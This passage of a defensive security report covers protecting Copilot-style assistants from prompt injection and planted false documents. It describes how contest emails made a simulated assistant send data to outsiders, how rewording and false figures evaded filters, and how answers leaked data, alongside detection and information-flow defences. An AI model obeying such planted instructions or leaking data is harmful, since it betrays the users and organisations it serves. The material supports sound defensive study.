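The rule stops Copilot from using email from any outside sender, including trusted suppliers and sister companies that run their own Microsoft 365 systems. Administrators can limit this loss by applying the rule only to likely targets, such as executives. The rule would probably not block an outside email that a colleague forwards, because the forwarded copy has an internal sender.

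Microsoft has postponed the full release from January to June 2027, according to the November update of its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). Organisations can use the preview until then.

**Restricted Content Discovery** can stop Copilot from finding files on a project site that guests edit, although Microsoft designed it for sites with confidential files. It hides colleagues' files on the site too. It doesn't change permissions, so guests can still add files and employees can still open them. Until July 2026, Copilot could find a file on a restricted site if the employee had recently used it, so a planted file would have become available to Copilot as soon as the employee opened it. Microsoft (2026) then removed that exception.

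According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the setting that hides SharePoint sites from Copilot's searches can't hide files in OneDrive, where employees keep and share their own documents. It also doesn't affect requests to summarise a document already open in Word. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to reach Copilot. Microsoft also warns that hiding too many sites makes answers less accurate because Copilot has less to search.

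**Restricted SharePoint Search** was the closest of these settings to an allowlist, but it was never a strict one. Microsoft's *Announcing Restricted SharePoint Search* says that Copilot could still use the employee's email, chats and OneDrive files, and anything people had shared with them directly. Copilot could therefore still have used an outsider's email or shared file.

Microsoft recommends Restricted Content Discovery as a replacement, but unlike Restricted SharePoint Search, it leaves a new site searchable until somebody hides it. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) warns that existing restrictions will not carry over automatically. If an organisation does nothing before 31 January 2027, Copilot could search more sites than before, including some that guests can edit.

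**Restricted Access Control** can reduce the number of people who can add content to a site by limiting access to named groups. If those groups contain no guests, a guest can't open the site or plant anything there, even if someone once shared it with them. Microsoft (2026) extended the setting to search results in July, so people no longer see results from sites it blocks them from opening. Where guests need to read a site, read-only access also stops them from planting content there.

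**Sensitivity-label rules** keep Copilot from using content with certain labels, such as "Highly Confidential". They protect confidential files such as salary reviews but do little against poisoning, because an attacker has no reason to put such a label on a false memo. Microsoft notes that a blocked item can still appear in an answer's citations.

Microsoft's *Domain exclusion for web grounding* (2026) describes a separate setting that lets administrators exclude up to 1,000 web domains from Copilot's web answers, but this doesn't affect email or files. None of these settings selects files by author, so to remove guests' content from Copilot's answers, an administrator has to hide the whole site, change the guests' rights or move their files elsewhere.

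## Filters, answer checks and limits on actions

Even an assistant with a short list of permitted sources reads text from people who might deceive it. Software can screen that text for signs of an attack, compare it with other sources before the assistant answers, or limit what the assistant does after reading it. Screening relies on hostile text looking different from ordinary text. Comparing sources relies on most of the retrieved passages being trustworthy. Limiting actions relies on the software tracking where each piece of text came from and controlling every channel through which data can leave.

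### Screening text for instructions

In March 2024, Microsoft announced Prompt Shields, a classifier for prompt injections (Zarfati, 2024). It looks for users' attempts to bypass the system's rules and for instructions hidden in emails, documents and web pages. Microsoft can run it on tool outputs as well as user input, so it can check an email that the assistant has just retrieved.

The same announcement introduced spotlighting, which marks retrieved text as data. One version puts random markers around each email and replaces the spaces between words with a short random string. The model has a standing rule not to follow instructions in text marked this way. An attacker can't predict the string, so they can't easily fake the end of an email and the start of a user's request.

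Microsoft has also offered developers a version that rewrites documents in base-64, an encoding that uses only 64 plain characters. The encoded text no longer looks like a request, but the model can still decode it. This version was off by default and made prompts longer. Either version makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a document but can't guarantee that it won't.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

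The largest public test of these defences was a contest run mainly by Microsoft researchers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated email assistant whose user asked only for summaries or for information on a project. Contestants tried to write emails that would make the assistant send a message to a specified address. At one level, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

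Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases. They knew which defences they faced and learned which stages each attempt had passed, but they never saw the assistant's answers. The table gives rounded figures for the first phase, which had about 371,000 attempts.

| Stage reached | Emails no defence flagged | Emails a defence flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
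| Assistant tried to send a message | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Message had the right address and content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeeded completely. Of the flagged emails, 19 per cent made the assistant try to send a message, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Emails that are better at controlling the assistant therefore seem to be easier to spot.

Even a low success rate per attempt leaves a risk, because an attacker needs only one success. At the level with the profit forecast, 60 per cent of the teams that took on Prompt Shields eventually beat it when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Only 17 per cent beat all the defences combined. Across all levels, teams that got past Prompt Shields failed 89 times on average before succeeding. A real attacker would get less feedback, and an employee might notice dozens of strange emails.

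Prompt Shields did badly because work email is full of requests. One successful entry looked like a chatty note from a colleague, which asked for a confirmation and said the boss was waiting for it. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the detectors on every first-phase email that had triggered the sending tool, two versions of Prompt Shields caught 60 and 68 per cent. They caught 43 and 49 per cent of emails from the second phase.

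A second language model judged whether each email contained an injection. It caught 99 per cent of first-phase attacks and 97 per cent of second-phase attacks, but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 genuine Enron emails. Prompt Shields flagged none of the genuine emails. The combined defence treated an email as suspicious if any detector flagged it, which raised the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent. In the second phase, nobody got past the combined defence with GPT-4o-mini.

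Newer models resist these attacks better, though unevenly. Without the detectors, the contest's emails succeeded 58 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 47 per cent on GPT-5 mini and 23 per cent on GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest. Ninety of them worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. They did not refine the attacks that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

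*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains from combining checks. The framework screens the user's input, ranks the parts of the prompt by trust and inspects the answer. It cut the attack success rate on three older models from 71.4 to 11.3 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent.

### A thousand false alarms for five poisoned documents

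A small false-alarm rate causes a lot of work when almost every document is genuine. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents, five of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90 per cent of poison and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else:

- Correct alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alarms: 99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 220 is correct. Checking them all would take 50 hours at three minutes each, and the reviewer would have to stay alert through hundreds of harmless files to recognise four or five bad ones.

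A filter with the language-model judge's rates from the contest would catch all five, but would also raise about 5,000 false alarms. Prompt Shields raised no false alarms on 1,000 Enron emails, but a test of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean 300 false alarms here. At its higher detection rate of 68 per cent, Prompt Shields would catch three or four of the five.

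The company could skip the review and hide every flagged document from the assistant. The assistant would then lose access to 1,000 genuine documents, perhaps including the travel policy, which could be flagged because it is full of instructions. Screening fewer documents works better. If all five poisoned items came from outside and the company screened only its 5,000 outside documents, it would get about 50 false alarms and the same four or five correct alarms. However, it would miss anything a colleague had planted.

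### Why a false hotel limit passes

The false hotel memo contains no instruction. It could differ from the true one in a single number, and nothing about 400 shows that it's wrong.

Some filters look for signs of tampering instead of commands. One measure is perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It is high for garbled text but low for fluent false text. *TriShieldRAG* cites tests of a perplexity filter on the planted passages from PoisonedRAG. The filter had a 25 per cent chance of rating a planted passage as more suspicious than a genuine one on one question set, and a 12 per cent chance on another. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the filter usually rated the planted passages as less suspicious than the genuine ones.

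Embeddings don't help either when an attacker edits a real document. In another test that the paper cites, changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 left the text's cosine similarity to the original above 0.999. The proposed remedy is to extract the figures and check them against a register of official values and the dates when updates are due. A company could keep such a register for its hotel limits, but it would cover only the facts someone had entered, and the assistant could read those directly from the register instead.

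TriShieldRAG's filter looks for repetitive wording, stock phrases and the user's question copied into the document. It stopped the poison for 99 of 100 questions when the planted passages began with the question. When the researchers left the question out and gave each passage an ordinary title, the filter caught none of the 500 passages, although their false claims hadn't changed.

### Comparing sources before answering

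An assistant might detect a false limit by comparing it with other documents. Three systems published between July and September 2026 try this in different ways.

**TriShieldRAG** filters passages, ranks the remaining ones by trust, and gives them to three models from different companies. It accepts an answer if at least two models agree on it. If all three disagree, it removes the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and holds one more vote.

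With a working filter, *TriShieldRAG* reduced attack success from 79 to 1 per cent on Natural Questions. When the planted passages got past the filter, attacks succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent without a defence. The vote among its three models failed because they all read the same passages. When every passage was planted, the models' agreement averaged 96 per cent, and 99 per cent of the answers were the attacker's. The second search also sometimes discarded a genuine passage after the models had only phrased the same answer differently.

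**RAGSentinel** looks for passages that affect a model differently from the rest. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, describe four main steps:

1. A separate small model reads the question alone, then the question with each retrieved passage. The system records how each passage changes the model's internal numbers.
2. It subtracts the average change, to remove what the passages have in common because they cover the same subject.
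3. It finds the centre of the remaining changes with a geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the others is smallest. A few extreme passages can't pull this point far.
4. It removes passages that lie far from the centre and from their neighbours, and gives the answering model at most half of the original set.

When one of ten passages was planted, this defence cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32–61 per cent to 3–11 per cent, depending on the model and question set. It also worked against planted instructions that dictated an answer. The average query took about one second instead of half a second. With no attack, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 76 to 61 per cent, while Mistral 7B's accuracy on MS MARCO did not fall.

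**TRIS** converts the retrieved passages into embeddings with a second model, groups them and keeps the largest group. It also discards passages whose opening words closely match the question. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) planted five poisoned passages per question and retrieved 50. The filter cut the attack success rate from 67 to 3 per cent on Natural Questions, from 87 to 14 on HotpotQA and from 64 to 4 on MS MARCO. When it had only five passages to group, attacks succeeded 85 to 93 per cent of the time.

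Rewording the copied question also evaded the check on opening words. With the reworded question, attack success on Natural Questions was 45 per cent with no defence and 32 per cent with the two checks. An optional third check prompts a language model for its existing knowledge and removes passages that contradict it. Adding this check reduced attack success to 15 per cent but took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per question.

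The optional check can't help with private company facts, which the model never learned. Bin Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training, and the check gave no verdict on any of them and removed no genuine passages. The other two checks caught all the planted passages. Only those two checks would protect a question about the hotel limit.

### One true memo and one false one

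Comparing sources works only while enough of them are genuine. *TriShieldRAG* states the assumption that poisoned passages remain a minority of those retrieved. The researchers expected the method to fail when half the passages were planted. In their measurements, planted passages began to look more consistent with the retrieved set than genuine ones when they made up 21 per cent of it on Natural Questions, 25 per cent on HotpotQA and 56 per cent on MS MARCO.

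In the Natural Questions test, attacks that evaded the filter succeeded 13 per cent of the time when one passage in five was planted, 42 per cent when two were and 60 per cent when three were. RAGSentinel's guarantee requires that fewer than half of the retrieved passages be planted, and it also sets conditions on how clearly the planted ones stand apart. In practice, wrong answers outnumbered correct ones once about four passages in ten were planted.

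In the hotel example, only two documents give a limit for Berlin, one true and one false. Half of the evidence is therefore poisoned, however many notes about parking the search also returns. RAGSentinel's calculation shows the problem exactly. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that the two memos cause in the small model, after the system has limited unusually large ones. If these are the only passages, subtracting the average leaves:

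z₁ = δ₁ − (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 = (δ₁ − δ₂)/2

z₂ = δ₂ − (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 = −z₁

The results are equal in size and opposite in direction, so the method cannot identify the true memo. If the search also returns several unrelated passages, the centre may lie among those, and the system could discard either or both memos.

Copying makes this worse. If two colleagues have repeated the false 400-euro limit in their own reports, three documents give that figure and only one gives the correct one, so a majority rule selects the false figure. The same rule would also work against honest changes. When finance raises the limit from 180 to 200 euros, older documents that quote 180 at first outnumber the new memo.

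An assistant could use the comparison to report the conflict, as Copilot did with the plain false sales report, instead of choosing one memo. The employee would see both limits and which one came from finance. This doesn't require a majority, but the model has to receive both memos.

### Limiting what the text can cause

A third approach is to limit the damage from hostile text that gets through. Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Microsoft (2025) says its own defences include blocking known ways of sending data out and asking users for consent.

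Ordinary code can remove every external link and image from an answer without judging whether any of them is hostile. An attacker's text can't change that rule, but the code blocks only the routes for leaking data that its developers knew about, and EchoLeak and ReLeak both used others.

An assistant can give the employee a chance to stop an action by asking first, for example by showing an email's recipient and text and waiting for approval. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that people get tired of such requests and that attackers can trick them into approving one. It therefore makes sense to ask only before actions that could do real damage.

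Software can use trust labels to decide many of these cases without asking anyone. It labels each piece of data by origin, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before taking an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to security research from the 1970s.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes recent systems that divide the work between two models. A planning model chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text directly, while a reading model handles that text but can't take any action. In CaMeL (2025), the planning model writes a program, and the system tracks where the program's data came from.

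### How FIDES handles an email

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can record who may read each piece of data and who could have written it. For two texts x and y combined into one, the labels are:

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

The symbol ∩ means only the people on both lists, so a summary of two files may go only to people who can read both. Anyone who could edit either file might have influenced the summary. The experiments used just two values for the writers' label, "trusted" and "untrusted".

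Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise their three latest emails and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send a payroll file to an outsider.

1. The planning model reads the employee's request, which counts as trusted, and asks for the emails.
2. The software fetches them, labels their text untrusted and stores it under a name such as "emails-1". The planning model sees only the name.
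3. The planning model asks the reading model to summarise "emails-1". The reading model sees the hostile instruction but has no tools to carry it out.
4. The software stores the summary as "summary-1", also labelled untrusted.
5. The planning model asks to send "summary-1" to the manager.
6. The software checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient came from trusted text, and that the manager may read the contents. It then inserts the summary and sends the message.

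The outsider's instruction never reaches the model that chooses the actions. The check on readers also protects against some indirect leaks. In the example where Bob's email tricks an assistant into proposing a date that matches the secret revenue, the date would inherit the revenue's label, so the assistant couldn't send it to Bob.

Sometimes the plan depends on what an email contains, such as whether it asks for a meeting. The reading model can then return only "yes" or "no", which makes it hard to pass on an instruction from the email. An outsider could still cause an unwanted calendar entry by asking for a meeting.

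### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks and corresponding attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its label checks on. The version tested did not include the yes-or-no restriction. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
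|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES's completion rate on office tasks was 16 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's, and the gap was far larger on banking and Slack tasks. Adding label checks to an ordinary agent usually lowered the completion rate even more, because a single untrusted email in its prompt blocked many later actions. FIDES avoids some of this blocking by keeping the email out of the planning model's prompt.

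Part of the loss came from the model making errors with stored names. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent, so current models may lose less. Other failures were by design, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the label checks forbid.

### What trust labels let through

FIDES can stop an email from changing who receives the summary, but not from adding a false statement to it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the reading model produce an empty summary. An email could also make the model state the hotel limit as 400 euros, and the assistant would send that summary to the manager as an authorised action. A stricter rule could require the message's contents to be trusted too, but then the assistant couldn't send a summary of any outside email.

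The scoring reflects this limit. AgentDojo's automatic check recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with label checks, but the researchers inspected the cases and reduced the count to zero. They did not count attacks that only changed text without redirecting the agent or leaking confidential data. That's reasonable for a test of unauthorised actions, but it excludes the kind of harm a false memo does.

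The protection also depends on where the software checks the labels. In these tests, FIDES checked them before tool calls and treated showing an answer to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, showing the answer sent the data out. A workplace assistant would also have to check labels before showing an answer, or block outside images.

Labels can miss information that travels indirectly. Suppose a program changes a value only if a secret condition is true. If the condition is false, CaMeL doesn't label the value, because the program never ran the line that would have changed it. The unchanged value can still reveal that the condition was false. *The LLMbda Calculus* uses cases like this to argue that the guarantee covers only the information flows that are tracked. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes two later systems that extend the tracking. NeuroTaint follows untrusted influence through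 both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted text affected the details of a sensitive action.

Someone also has to decide whose files to trust. If every colleague's files are trusted, an instruction planted by a colleague can reach the planning model. The self-copying Word attack, which still worked after Microsoft tried twice to stop it, would raise the same problem unless the text kept its "untrusted" label when an employee saved it in a new report. Keeping the label would help contain the attack, but over time it would probably mark a large share of the company's documents as untrusted.

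| Defence | False content | Injected instructions | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening text | Misses a plausible false figure | Catches many, but misses some that read like ordinary requests | Prevents it only by catching the instruction first |
| Comparing sources | Helps when several genuine passages agree, but can't settle one against one | Can remove a planted passage that stands out from the rest | Prevents it only by removing the passage with the instruction |
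| Limiting actions | Lets a false sentence into an answer or summary | Blocks unauthorised actions, though the text can still distort a summary | Blocks it at every exit the software checks |
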